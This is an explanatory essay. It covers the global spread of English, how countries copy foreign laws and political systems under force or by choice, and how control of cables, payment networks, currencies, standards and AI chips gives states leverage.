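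In the 2011 Indian census, only about 260,000 people gave English as their first language, or 0.02 percent of the population. Another 83 million named it as their second language and 46 million as their third. Altogether, about 10.6 percent of Indians claimed to know some English. The census did not test anyone's English, and a later survey for the Lok Foundation found that only about 6 percent said they could speak it. Newspaper readership also suggests that English had limited reach. According to Montaut, the leading Hindi daily had 21.2 million readers in 2006, and the leading English one had 7.9 million.

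### Growth after independence

India's leaders debated in 1949 whether to keep English. B. R. Ambedkar, who chaired the committee that drafted the constitution, said Hindi did not yet have the precise vocabulary laws required. Another member, R. V. Dhulekar, thought Macaulay, who had promoted English education in India, would laugh at them for keeping the language. They settled on Hindi as the official language, with English alongside it for fifteen years. Speakers of southern languages such as Tamil feared that Hindi would give northerners an advantage in examinations and government jobs. As the deadline approached, these fears led to deadly riots in Madras in 1965. English was hardly anyone's first language, so using it was fairer to most candidates. Parliament extended its use indefinitely.

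Schools then brought English to many more people than colonial governments had taught. In India, the share of people who could read rose from about 18 percent in 1951 to about 74 percent in 2011. But the number of English speakers there has recently grown no faster than the population. About 7 percent of Indians named English as a second language in 2011, compared with about 8 percent in an earlier census that Montaut reports. The next census, postponed from 2021, is due in 2027.

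American leadership gave people a reason to learn English even in countries Britain had never ruled. Before 1914, scientists published in German and French about as much as in English. By the 1990s, more than 90 percent of papers in the natural sciences were in English. The two world wars had badly damaged German science, and the United States had become the largest funder of research. American films, firms and universities also encouraged people to learn English. Rwanda, a former Belgian colony, switched its schools from French to English in 2008.

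*Ethnologue*, a catalogue of the world's languages, counts about 1.5 billion English speakers, a little under a fifth of humanity. Fewer than 400 million of them speak it as a first language. Estimates depend heavily on how well someone has to speak English to count, and in 2008 the linguist David Crystal thought the total might already be two billion. On either estimate, most people do not speak English, and most English speakers use another language at home.

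The spread of English no longer depends on Britain. Since Britain left the European Union in 2020, Ireland and Malta have been the only members where English is an official language. Yet in a 2024 survey for the European Commission, 47 percent of people in the Union said they could hold a conversation in English as a foreign language.

### The value of a language to a learner

The Dutch sociologist Abram de Swaan proposed a way to measure how useful a language is in *Words of the World* (2001). He multiplied the share of all people who speak it by the share of multilingual people who speak it, and called the result the Q-value. The second share matters because multilingual people connect groups that could not otherwise talk to each other. With *P* speakers of a language in a population of *N*, and *C* speakers of it among the *M* people who are multilingual,

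Q = (*P*/*N*) × (*C*/*M*)

On a hypothetical island of 100 people, 40 are bilingual. Language A has 50 speakers, of whom 36 are bilingual, so its Q-value is 50/100 × 36/40, or 0.45. Language B has 60 speakers, of whom 24 are bilingual, so its Q-value is 60/100 × 24/40, or 0.36. A newcomer who speaks neither should learn A, although fewer people speak it.

The best choice can be different for someone who already lives on the island. Suppose the remaining language is C, and 20 of the bilinguals speak A and B, 16 speak A and C, and 4 speak B and C. Someone who speaks only C can already talk to 16 of the 50 speakers of A, but only 4 of the 60 speakers of B. The formula, applied to all the languages a person speaks, gives 0.64 for C and A and 0.86 for C and B, so B is the better choice for this islander.

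The Q-value helps explain why a common language is so hard to displace. Each person who learns English as a second language makes it more useful to the next learner, whether or not Britain or America is still powerful. Greek had the same advantage in the eastern Mediterranean, where even Roman officials used it. Machine translation might weaken this effect by letting people communicate without a shared language.

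De Swaan's measure leaves out pay, prestige and resentment. Within India, Hindi scores far higher than English on this measure, since more than half the population knows Hindi and about a tenth knows English. Many southerners chose English anyway, because it offered jobs and because Hindi would have given native Hindi speakers an advantage.

### Does a language carry values?

The linguist Robert Phillipson thinks the usual story, that people freely chose English, understates the role of power. In *Linguistic Imperialism* (1992), he argued that British and American agencies promoted English in ways that kept it above other languages and kept those who spoke it well above other people. One of his main examples is a 1961 conference of English teachers at Makerere in Uganda. He traced to it several mistaken beliefs that shaped later teaching, including that schools should teach English only through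 English and that the ideal teacher is a native speaker. These beliefs created work for British and American experts and textbook publishers, and pushed local languages out of the classroom.

Other scholars reply that Phillipson makes learners look too passive. Joseph Bisong, a Nigerian linguist, pointed out in 1995 that Nigerian parents who chose English-language schools wanted their children to learn English without giving up another language. The applied linguist Janina Brutt-Griffler found that British officials in Asia and Africa often tried to restrict English teaching because they feared educated subjects would demand office jobs or political rights.

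Some of the people Indian society treated worst welcomed English. Savitribai Phule, who ran schools for girls and lower-caste children, published a poem in 1854 that praised "Mother English" for bringing knowledge to the Shudras, the lowest of the four main Hindu castes. Caste rules had barred them from studying Sanskrit texts. Ambedkar, born into an "untouchable" caste, later used his English education and Western law to fight caste discrimination. But Krishna points out that traditional scholars of Sanskrit and Persian lost their patronage to the new schools.

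The language people are using can affect their immediate responses. In a 2010 experiment, the psychologists Oludamini Ogunnaike, Yarrow Dunham and Mahzarin Banaji measured how quickly bilingual Moroccans associated Moroccan and French names with good and bad words. Participants favoured Moroccan names more strongly when tested in Arabic than in French. This does not show a lasting change in belief. According to the World Values Survey, countries moved further apart on obedience and sexual morality between the 1980s and the 2010s, even as English was spreading quickly.

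Phillipson's case that English reinforces inequality is much stronger than his case that it makes its speakers think like Britons or Americans. In the Lok Foundation survey, about 40 percent of rich Indians said they could speak English, compared with fewer than 2 percent of the poor, so requiring English for a good job mostly favours people who already have money. The independence movements that organised in English are evidence against the claim that the language changes how its speakers think.

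African novelists disagreed about whether to write in English. Chinua Achebe of Nigeria thought he could reshape English to express African experience. Ngũgĩ wa Thiong'o of Kenya thought that writing in English kept Africans mentally dependent, and he drafted a novel in his own language, Gikuyu, on toilet paper in prison. He published it in 1980, then translated it into English himself as *Devil on the Cross*.

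## Did countries copy the dominant power because they were forced or because they wanted to?

Many people in former colonies chose to learn English, but often because good jobs required it. Governments have copied foreign laws and political systems for similarly mixed reasons. Social scientists try to separate force from choice by studying which countries adopted a policy, when, and what they stood to lose by refusing. They have found plenty of evidence for both, but much less for the common belief that societies keep what they chose and discard what others forced on them.

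### Four routes

Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), in the *Introduction* to a set of studies on the spread of free markets and democracy, describe four ways a policy can spread from one country to another. Under coercion, a powerful state, or an organisation it influences, uses force, threats or money to get a weaker state to adopt a policy it would rather not have. Under competition, a government may cut company taxes because a rival for the same investors has just done so. Under learning, a government adopts a policy because it has seen it work abroad and expects it to work at home. Under emulation, a government copies a policy without good evidence that it works, because it looks like something a modern state ought to have or because similar countries have it.

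| Route | Who should adopt | When | If the pressure or incentive ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion | States that depend on the powerful one | When it makes demands or offers money | The policy probably lapses |
| Competition | Rivals for the same buyers and investors | Soon after a rival adopts | It lasts while rivals keep it |
| Learning | Governments that can observe earlier adopters | After a visible success | It lasts until the evidence changes |
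| Emulation | Countries with ties to the model or its experts | As the policy comes to seem normal | It lasts on paper, perhaps not in practice |

Simmons and colleagues set out to explain adoption rather than survival, so the last column is an inference from their reasoning.

The studies reviewed found that countries adopted different policies for different reasons, and none found direct American pressure to be the main one. Developing countries were much more likely to sign treaties protecting foreign investors when their main competitors had signed. Countries that borrowed from the International Monetary Fund also signed more often, possibly under pressure. After the United States reformed its company taxes in 1986, competition for investment led other countries to follow, especially those with similar market economies. Democracy spread mostly between neighbours, as pro-democracy groups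 in one country strengthened those in the next.

Governments can also learn the wrong lesson from other countries if they overlook some of the evidence. Suppose a government thinks there is a 40 percent chance that cutting public employment helps growth. It expects 70 percent of the countries that make cuts to grow faster if cuts help, and 40 percent if they don't. It then watches three countries grow faster after cuts and three fail to. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, its estimate should fall to about 31 percent. If it noticed only the three successes, its estimate would rise to about 78 percent. Chang Kil Lee and David Strang found a similar bias among rich countries in the 1980s and 1990s. These countries acted on evidence that smaller public sectors helped growth and heavily discounted evidence that larger ones did.

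Forced and voluntary copying are hard to tell apart in practice. The political scientist James Vreeland argues that governments often want the conditions attached to IMF loans, which can look like coercion, because the conditions help them push through reforms that voters or parliament would resist. Foreign influence is similarly hard to identify in the case of the Latin American economists who trained at the University of Chicago and took free-market ideas home. Simmons and colleagues point out that their governments may have sent them there because they already liked those ideas.

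### How elites come to accept a leader's norms

Countries that are forced to copy a dominant power can also come to believe in its norms later. In *Socialization and Hegemonic Power* (1990), G. John Ikenberry and Charles Kupchan asked how leaders of weaker states come to believe in a dominant power's norms rather than just complying with them. Sometimes persuasion changes leaders' beliefs first, and their policies change as a result. More often, they argue, the dominant state changes policy first, by offering money or protection or by occupying a country and rebuilding its institutions, and beliefs change afterwards. They expect this mainly after wars and political crises, when old elites have lost their authority. They also think elites' views matter much more than the public's. European crowds cheered Woodrow Wilson after the First World War, but the leaders who negotiated the peace with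 him were far less impressed.

West Germany after 1945 roughly fits this account. In a 1959 survey, only 7 percent of West Germans named their political institutions as something they were proud of, compared with 85 percent of Americans. By 1978 the West German figure was 31 percent. West Germany adopted these institutions under occupation, and pride in them took decades to grow. Rising incomes may have contributed more to that pride than anything the occupiers taught.

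### Soft power and its measurement

The American political scientist Joseph Nye coined the term soft power in 1990 for the ability to get others to want what you want through attraction rather than force or payment. He thought it came from a country's culture, political values and foreign policy. The political scientist Samuel Huntington objected that a culture attracts foreigners mainly when its home country is rich and strong, which would make soft power mostly a by-product of economic and military power. Nye replied that using force can destroy attraction, as when the Soviet Union lost many admirers in western Europe by invading Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968.

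Recent polls support Nye's reply. In ten high-income countries that the Pew Research Center surveyed in both 2024 and 2025, the median share of people with a favourable view of the United States fell from 51 to 35 percent. The share with a favourable view of China rose from 23 to 32 percent. In Mexico, favourable views of the United States fell from 61 to 29 percent. American wealth and military power hardly changed between the surveys, but the country had a new president, who had threatened allies with tariffs.

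Polls like these measure how much people like a country, but liking a country does not commit anyone to copying its laws. The consultancy Brand Finance publishes a broader soft power index, which in January 2026 ranked the United States first with 74.9 points out of 100, down from 79.5 a year earlier, and China second with 73.5. The index counts how familiar and influential people think a country is, as well as its reputation, so a strong country scores well partly because it is strong. For that reason, the index cannot settle Nye's argument with Huntington.

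### The transplant effect

Laws offer a better test than polls, because researchers can compare how well the same kind of law works in different places. A legal transplant is a body of law that one society developed and another put into force. *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect* (Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard, 2001) covers 49 countries that economists had already used to link English common law with stronger financial markets. It classes ten as origins, which developed their modern legal systems largely by themselves: Austria, Britain, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and the United States. The other 39 received theirs from abroad, mostly in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.

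They then classed 11 of the 39 as "receptive", either because they had adapted the foreign law to local conditions or because their people already knew its basic principles. Australia qualifies on the second ground because of its British settlers. The other 28 were "unreceptive". The idea is that people use courts only if the law makes sense to them, and that judges and lawyers can improve only a law they understand. In early twentieth-century China, for example, many firms called themselves limited liability companies but remained unincorporated family businesses.

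To measure how well legal institutions worked, Berkowitz and colleagues combined survey ratings from 1980 to 1995 for the efficiency of judges, the rule of law, corruption and the risks of expropriation and broken contracts. The resulting index, which they call legality, runs from 0 to about 22. Their final equation for it was

legality = constant − 3.02*U* − 2.06*F* + 4.27*O*

where *U* is 1 for an unreceptive transplant, *F* is 1 for a country with French-style law, *O* is 1 for a member of the OECD (a club of mostly rich democracies), and each is 0 otherwise. Receptive transplants did as well as origins, once the equation allowed for the other factors. Unreceptive ones scored about 3 points lower, or 70 percent of a standard deviation. The penalty for French law was smaller, and with different ratings from 1997–98 it became smaller still and statistically doubtful, while the penalty for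 unreceptive transplants grew.

A country's legal family predicted how well its statutes protected investors, as earlier research had found, but the way the country had received its law made almost no difference to that. How the law worked in practice depended more on how the country had received it than on its legal family.

Countries with poor legal institutions also tended to have lower incomes. Colombia's income per head was $1,400 in 1994, and Berkowitz and colleagues estimate that it would have been about $3,785 if the country had been receptive to the foreign law it adopted. This estimate extrapolates from a correlation, so it deserves little confidence as a forecast for any one country.

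A bigger weakness is that the two groups differ in much besides their legal history. By 1994, 18 of the 21 origins and receptive transplants belonged to the OECD, but only 4 of the 28 unreceptive transplants. The equation controls for OECD membership, but with so few exceptions it cannot cleanly separate the effect of the transplant from whatever else made these countries rich and stable. A government able to compare foreign codes and adapt them probably already had good lawyers and officials, who would have improved the courts anyway.

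The study also makes a simple contrast between imposed and chosen law hard to defend. Colombia was independent when it copied Spain's commercial code of 1829 almost blindly. It left out the requirement that the state approve new corporations, apparently without considering the effect on business. Later in the century it followed Chilean law and made approval compulsory, when most other countries had stopped requiring it. Colombia made both decisions freely, yet in the 1980s and 1990s its legal institutions were among the weakest of the 49 countries studied.

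### Waves and reversals

Political systems often spread in sudden waves. *From Shocks to Waves* (Gunitsky, 2014) attributes these waves to hegemonic shocks, which are abrupt changes in the relative strength of the great powers. After a shock, the winner can impose its system of government by force or win over other states with trade and aid. Other countries can also see which system performs better, and some copy the winner without prompting. Democracy spread after both world wars and the Soviet collapse. Fascism spread in the 1930s, when the Depression had discredited the American model and Germany was recovering quickly. Communism spread after the Soviet victory in 1945.

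The statistical test uses about 7,000 observations, one per country per year from 1900 to 2000. *Robustness Checks*, a supplement to the article, reports that when the American share of the leading states' power rose, countries tended to be more democratic the following year. This held after allowing for income, neighbouring democracies and other factors, and in five of six versions that measured power by economic output. Gains in the Soviet share were associated with less democracy, as were gains in Nazi Germany's share, though the German result was clear only when averaged over five years. The evidence is weaker than the number of observations suggests, because they contain only a handful of shocks to the balance of power, and each world war also changed much else.

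The Soviet collapse fits Gunitsky's theory least well. In a discussion of his book *Aftershocks* (Hyde, Edelstein and colleagues, 2019, *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 22*), Kyle Lascurettes points out that the usual index of national power put the Soviet Union above the United States in the mid-1980s. Most of the drop in the Soviet score came between 1990 and 1992, after communist governments in eastern Europe had begun to fall. The loss of those governments may therefore have caused much of the decline in Soviet power, rather than the other way round. Gunitsky accepts that Soviet domestic reforms may have caused the collapse, but replies that its effects on other countries followed the usual pattern.

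Democratic waves usually recede. As Gunitsky put it on Page 99 Test (2017), a blog about books, failure is "baked" into them from the start. His working paper *From the Spring of Nations to the Arab Spring* (2014) gives four reasons:

- **Broken coalitions.** Workers, merchants and army officers unite against a ruler, then quarrel over taxes and wages once he has gone.
- **Learning by autocrats.** After Zambia's president lost an election in 1991, other African leaders began advising each other on how to hold elections without losing them.
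- **Overconfidence.** Reformers see a neighbour succeed and try the same where they have little chance.
- **Fading pressure.** The great powers lose interest. Western governments tied aid to democracy in Africa after the Cold War, but by the mid-1990s many had other priorities.

The waves also provide a rough test of whether voluntary adoption lasts longer. The wave after the First World War was the most voluntary, because the United States did little to promote democracy in Europe and the new states mostly copied the winners. It was also among the least successful, since over a dozen new European states adopted democratic institutions and nearly all of them were no longer democracies by 1939. Gunitsky calls the rollback total, which slightly overstates it because Finland stayed democratic.

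Countries sometimes keep a political system that was forced on them even after the force is withdrawn. After 1945 the United States and its allies imposed democracy on West Germany and Japan under military occupation, and it has lasted in both. The communism that the Soviet Union imposed on eastern Europe at the same time lasted four decades, but collapsed within months once Moscow made clear that it would no longer send troops.

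Familiarity may explain some of the difference. Germany had been a democracy from 1919 to 1933, and Japan had elected a lower house of parliament since 1890. Poland had no comparable experience of communism, and Hungary had only a few months of Soviet-style rule in 1919. But American pressure on West Germany and Japan never fully ended. Both remained allies with American bases and access to the American market, so they do not show what would have happened if the Americans had left. *Democratic Waves in Historical Perspective* (2018), a later article by Gunitsky, compares thirteen democratic waves over more than two centuries and finds that their success rates varied widely.

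### Japan's and Turkey's chosen codes

Japan is the standard example of a country that chose foreign law. In 1858, under the threat of Western warships, its government signed treaties that put foreign residents under their own consuls' courts and limited Japan's control of its tariffs. The Meiji government, which took power in 1868, wanted to end these treaties, but Western governments would not give up their courts until Japan had laws they found acceptable.

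Japan reorganised its own courts in the 1870s, and judges began applying some Western rules case by case. A French jurist, Gustave Boissonade, drafted a criminal code and much of a civil code, which Japan enacted in 1890. Conservatives complained that the civil code would destroy loyalty and filial piety, and parliament postponed it. Japanese scholars then compared other countries' codes and wrote a new one based mainly on German law. It was fully in force by 1898. Berkowitz and colleagues treat this as a model of adaptation, because the code left much room for local custom. Britain agreed in 1894 to give up its courts in Japan, and closed them in 1899, after the new codes took effect.

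Turkey was under less direct pressure when it adopted European law. Foreigners had long held similar legal privileges in the Ottoman Empire, and in 1920 the victors of the First World War planned to divide up much of what is now Turkey. Mustafa Kemal's army defeated that plan, and the peace treaty of 1923 abolished the privileges, although Turkey agreed to employ European legal advisers for several years. In 1926 Kemal's government, whose justice minister had studied law in Switzerland, adopted the Swiss civil code with few changes and based its criminal code on Italy's. The new civil code banned polygamy, required a civil marriage ceremony and gave daughters the same inheritance as sons.

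Legal scholars disagree about how well one country can borrow another's laws. Bakardjieva Engelbrekt's *Legal and Economic Discourses on Legal Transplants* describes a debate that began in the 1970s between Otto Kahn-Freund and Alan Watson. Kahn-Freund thought that some laws were like a carburettor, which a mechanic can move from one car to another, while others were like a kidney, which a new body may reject. Watson replied that rules had moved between very different societies throughout history, largely because lawyers find it easier to borrow a prestigious rule than to invent one.

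Turkey's marriage law supports both accounts, depending on the date. Turkey formally adopted its Swiss-based civil code within a few months, but practice took most of a century to catch up. For decades many couples married only before an imam, and from 1933 parliament passed a series of laws to legitimise their children. Yet the code survived, and in recent national surveys well over nine in ten married women have had a civil ceremony. A new civil code in 2002 kept the Swiss foundations but no longer made the husband head of the family.

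### Pressure to reform and freedom over the model

Japan had little choice about whether to adopt Western-style law, because refusing would have left foreign consuls judging cases on Japanese soil. It had much more choice about whose law to adopt and how to change it, so calling its codes either forced or voluntary is misleading. Colombia was free to decide both questions, but it handled the second badly. The European lawyers who revived Roman law in the Middle Ages were also free to decide both.

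If the transplant study is right, a country's freedom to adapt a foreign law does more to make the law work than its freedom to refuse it. A dominant power that wanted its laws to last would then do better to insist on a result and let local lawyers write the text. Japan's family law is an example. The code of 1898 gave the male head of a household wide authority over its members, including a say in whom they married. In 1947, under the American occupation, Japanese jurists rewrote these rules to give husbands and wives equal rights, a kind of change some of them had wanted for years. Japan kept the new rules after the occupation ended in 1952 and never restored the old ones, even though it had chosen those for itself.

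A country that chose its law under pressure can also impose that law on others. Bakardjieva Engelbrekt lists Japan, South Korea and Taiwan as places where German codes were "voluntarily introduced". This is misleading for Korea. Japan annexed it in 1910 and from 1912 applied its own German-style civil code there, with exceptions for family and inheritance law. South Korea became independent in 1948 and in 1960 replaced the colonial code with one still largely German in structure.

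## What does control of money, communications and technical standards achieve?

A state can put pressure on others by controlling a network they need, such as the one that carries payment orders between banks. Britain cut Germany's telegraph cables within hours of declaring war in 1914, and the United States and the European Union have cut Iranian and Russian banks off from most international payments. Such measures have sometimes changed a government's conduct within a few years or even weeks, but there is little sign that they change what people believe. They also give other states a reason to build their own networks.

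### Hubs and chokepoints

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) argues that global networks tend to concentrate on a few hubs because hubs save money. Connecting 11,000 banks directly to one another would take about 60 million lines, while connecting each of them to a central exchange takes 11,000. New banks join the exchange that most others already use, so a rival has to persuade many banks to move at once.

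Companies build these hubs for their own reasons, and governments later find two political uses for them. Governments can watch the traffic, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could see every inmate. They can also cut users off, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect.

A state can use a network's hub to watch or cut off others only if it has legal or physical control of the hub, its laws let officials give orders to whoever runs it, and users have no good substitute. Much of the world's internet traffic passed through American cables, data centres and companies, and after 2001 American law let the government collect foreigners' data from them. But the government had few legal means of ordering those companies to cut a country off, and successive presidents thought an open internet served American interests,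 so the United States watched a great deal of traffic but rarely blocked any. Oil is harder to control because it has so many sellers that blocking any single point would not close the market.

Farrell and Newman expect users to stay with a hub only while the benefits outweigh the costs. Suppose a payment network saves a country $1 billion a year compared with the next best system, and being cut off would cost it $50 billion. Staying makes sense if the country puts the yearly chance of a cut-off below 2 percent. Cutting off one user can push other users' estimates above that level, even if nobody has threatened them. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the state's gain as a bargaining advantage, which is much less than influence over what others think is right.

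### Britain's telegraph cables

In the 1890s British companies owned about two thirds of the world's undersea telegraph cables. The government wanted routes to its colonies that no foreign power could tap or cut. It completed the All-Red Line, named after the colour of the Empire on British maps, in 1902, when a Pacific cable linked Canada to Australia and New Zealand. In 1911 the Committee of Imperial Defence calculated that an enemy would have to cut 49 cables to isolate Britain, 15 to isolate Canada and 5 to isolate South Africa.

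Germany had far fewer cables. It had laid two to New York, in 1900 and 1904, partly to avoid depending on British ones, but both ran through the English Channel. Early on 5 August 1914 the British cable ship *Alert* cut them, along with three other German cables.

Germany then had to use radio, which anyone could pick up, or borrow lines from neutral countries. In January 1917 its foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, proposed an alliance with Mexico in a coded message that went through London on an American diplomatic cable. British codebreakers read it, and American newspapers printed it on 1 March. The United States declared war five weeks later, although German submarine attacks on American ships were probably a bigger reason than the message.

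British control of the cables also meant that much of the war news in American papers came through London. Two years of this news had not persuaded most Americans to fight by November 1916, when they re-elected Woodrow Wilson, whose supporters campaigned on the slogan that he had kept the country out of the war.

Farrell and Newman recount that British planners could see where strategic goods were going because of London's role in trade, finance and insurance. The historian Nicholas Lambert describes extensive plans to use this position to disrupt enemy economies in the First World War. On his account, ministers gave up the most aggressive version soon after the war began because it was hurting British traders and angering the United States. Other naval historians doubt that the government had ever fully accepted such a plan.

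Other countries soon looked for substitutes for British cables. Germany had been developing long-distance radio since before the First World War. In 1919 the US Navy helped set up an American company, RCA, largely to prevent British control of international radio. By the late 1920s radio was so much cheaper than cable that British cable companies were in serious financial trouble.

### Sterling and the Suez crisis

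Under the gold standard, a government promised to exchange its currency for a fixed amount of gold. The system spread from Britain, which put little pressure on countries outside the Empire to adopt it. Germany did so in the early 1870s and Japan in 1897, each with the help of money it had taken from a defeated enemy. Both wanted cheaper loans and easier trade with countries already on gold. By 1913 sterling made up just under half of the known foreign money that governments and central banks held in reserve for emergencies. When Britain left gold in September 1931, more than a dozen countries followed within months.

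In 1956 the United States put financial pressure on Britain to withdraw from Egypt. Egypt had nationalised the Suez Canal, and Britain and France had invaded with Israel's help. Investors sold sterling, and Britain needed a loan from the International Monetary Fund to defend it. The United States would not support the loan until Britain agreed to withdraw. Britain accepted a ceasefire about a week after the first air raids, and its last troops left before Christmas. Historians disagree about how much the financial pressure mattered compared with Soviet threats and opposition at the UN, but most consider it important.

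The prime minister, Anthony Eden, never accepted that he had been wrong and defended the invasion in his memoirs four years later. British governments afterwards stayed close to Washington. French leaders concluded instead that they could not rely on the United States, and France tested its own atomic bomb in 1960.

### SWIFT, Iran and Russia

Banks send each other payment orders through SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels. European and American banks set it up in 1973 because they feared depending on a system owned by a single New York bank. By 2016, Farrell and Newman report, it had about 11,000 members in more than 200 countries. In 1992 SWIFT refused to let an international body that fights money laundering see its records. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury demanded the data with legal orders, and SWIFT gave way. It could hardly refuse, because it kept a copy of its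 records in Virginia.

In 2012 the United States and the European Union used SWIFT to punish Iran for its nuclear programme. A Senate committee approved language that would have allowed sanctions on SWIFT itself, and in March the EU banned SWIFT from serving the Iranian banks on its sanctions list. Iran's oil exports roughly halved in two years, but the EU also stopped buying Iranian oil that summer, so nobody can separate the effects of the two measures. Iran accepted strict limits on its nuclear work in 2015, and getting its banks back on SWIFT was one of its main demands.

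President Trump abandoned the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, and SWIFT suspended Iranian banks again, although European governments objected. Britain, France and Germany created a separate channel called INSTEX for trade with Iran, but it completed only one transaction and closed in 2023. European companies could use it legally, but most had far more business in the United States than in Iran and did not want to risk losing it. Iran had kept to the agreement's nuclear limits while the bargain lasted, but from 2019 it broke them one after another.

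Russia was larger and better prepared. After it annexed Crimea in 2014, Western politicians talked of cutting it off from SWIFT, and its central bank responded by building a domestic messaging system, SPFS. When Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the EU removed seven Russian banks from SWIFT and later added others, but it didn't remove Gazprombank, because European countries were still paying for Russian gas through it. Western governments also froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. In April 2022, the International Monetary Fund forecast that Russia's economy would shrink by 8.5 percent that year, but it shrank by less than 2 percent. Russia was still fighting three years after the invasion. The yuan's share of payments for Russian exports rose from under 1 percent before the invasion to about a third by the end of 2023.

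Larger samples also suggest that sanctions work best when their aims are limited. In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), Gary Hufbauer and colleagues counted about a third of some 200 cases since 1914 as at least partly successful. The success rate was about half when the aim was a modest change of policy and under a third when it was a change of government. The political scientist Robert Pape re-examined 40 cases that an earlier edition had counted as successes and accepted only five.

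There is less evidence about people's convictions. In a University of Maryland telephone survey in 2019, a year after the sanctions returned, 86 percent of Iranians had an unfavourable view of the United States, the highest figure in its thirteen years of polling there. Some people may have been afraid to give a stranger any other answer, but that was also true in earlier years.

### The dollar and its substitutes

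The dollar gives the United States a stronger hold over banks than SWIFT does, because most dollar payments pass through banks on American soil. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty in the United States to moving money for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba, and paid almost $9 billion.

| Measure | Dollar | Euro | Yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official reserves, mid-2026 | 56.7% | About 20% | About 2% |
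| Payments over SWIFT by value, 2025 | Nearly half | Over a fifth | About 3% |
| Currency trades, April 2025 (shares add up to 200%, since each trade involves two currencies) | 89% | 29% | 8.5% |

The dollar's share of central bank reserves was 56.7 percent in mid-2026, down from above 70 percent in 2001, according to EconoTimes' *Dollar's Reserve Share Slips to 56.70% as Central Banks Expect More Gold* (2026). The share rises and falls for reasons that have little to do with sanctions. A central bank with $60 in dollars and $40 worth of euros has 60 percent of its reserves in dollars. If the euro gains 10 percent against the dollar, the dollar's share drops to 57.7 percent without any sale. Kwende, Nephew and Sánchez-Muñoz (2025), in *Dollar's Share of Reserves Held Steady in Second Quarter*, attribute nearly all of a fall in spring 2025 to exchange rates. In early 2026, after war broke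 out between the United States and Iran, the share rose from 56.4 to 57.1 percent, according to Econbrowser's *US Dollar Reserves, US-Iran War +1 Month*.

Official reserves also leave out a lot of government money. The Council on Foreign Relations' *De-reservification, Not De-dollarization* (2026) reports that China's five largest state banks hold $2.5 trillion in foreign currency. Chinese commercial banks keep about 70 percent of their foreign-currency assets abroad in dollars, compared with 55 percent of official reserves when China last published a figure. China, which perhaps has the most to fear from American financial sanctions, has moved dollars out of its reserves but still owns a huge amount.

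Central banks say they want to diversify away from the dollar. La Tribune's *Les banques centrales accélèrent leur diversification du dollar vers l'or et l'euro* (2026) describes a survey of reserve managers in which only 5 percent expected to add dollars, compared with 16 percent for euros and 32 percent for gold. Central banks bought more than 1,000 tonnes of gold in each of the three years after the West froze Russia's reserves, about twice their earlier average. Foreign sanctions cannot reach gold in a country's own vault, but paying for imports with gold is awkward.

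China's own payment system, CIPS, opened in 2015 and handled about $24 trillion in 2024. CHIPS, the main private system for large dollar payments, handles that much in under three weeks. Many banks still use SWIFT to send the messages for CIPS payments. Substitutes like CIPS can keep a sanctioned country trading, as Russia has shown, but few countries with a choice have preferred them.

### Technical standards

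A technical standard lets equipment from different makers work together. Countries often adopt one because others already use it. In 1884 a conference in Washington voted by 22 to 1 to measure longitude from Greenwich, in London, mainly because about 72 percent of the world's shipping tonnage already used charts based on it. France abstained. It adopted Greenwich time in 1911, but French lawmakers avoided naming Greenwich by defining the new legal time as Paris time minus 9 minutes and 21 seconds.

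Governments have had trouble imposing standards that users do not want. In the 1980s European governments, and later the American government, backed OSI, an internationally agreed set of rules for connecting computers. Engineers and universities were already using TCP/IP, which American researchers had developed with military funding, and it became the standard because it was free and it worked.

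American leaders hoped the internet would spread political freedom. China connected to it in 1994, and more than a billion people there now use it, but the government blocks foreign news sites and deletes criticism of the Communist Party. China has been able to censor the internet while using the same basic American protocols ever since it connected, because they specify only how computers exchange data and leave governments free to control what people read.

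In 2013, Edward Snowden leaked documents showing how much internet traffic American intelligence agencies were collecting. Engineers who set the internet's standards declared mass surveillance a form of attack and promoted encryption. The share of web pages loaded over an encrypted connection rose from about 30 percent in 2014 to about 80 percent in 2020, though some of the increase would have happened anyway to protect against ordinary criminals. The United States also gave up its formal role in overseeing internet domain names in 2016, partly because the leaks had made that role hard to defend.

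### AI chips and the American export programme

AI chips come close to meeting all of Farrell and Newman's conditions. Nvidia in the United States designs most of the best ones, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and only ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines that print their finest circuits. American rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology. The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands later limited exports of chipmaking machines.

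Chinese companies could still rent banned chips in other countries' data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security tried to stop this in November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres must check who owns their customers, so the United States can monitor this trade as well as block it. Officials think buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil are too likely to pass chips on, so chips supplied to those countries also need a licence, with an exemption for American companies there. American law let the Commerce Department impose all this without consulting anyone first, as CyberScoop's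 *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) explains.

The controls have hurt Chinese AI companies. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than money. The controls have also helped Chinese chipmakers find customers. In 2025 Chinese officials told state-funded data centres to use domestic chips. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that year that the company's share of the Chinese market for advanced chips had gone from 95 percent to zero. He wanted the controls relaxed, so he had reason to stress the loss. China was trying to replace foreign chips before 2022, and American sanctions on the telecoms firm ZTE in 2018 had made the effort much more urgent.

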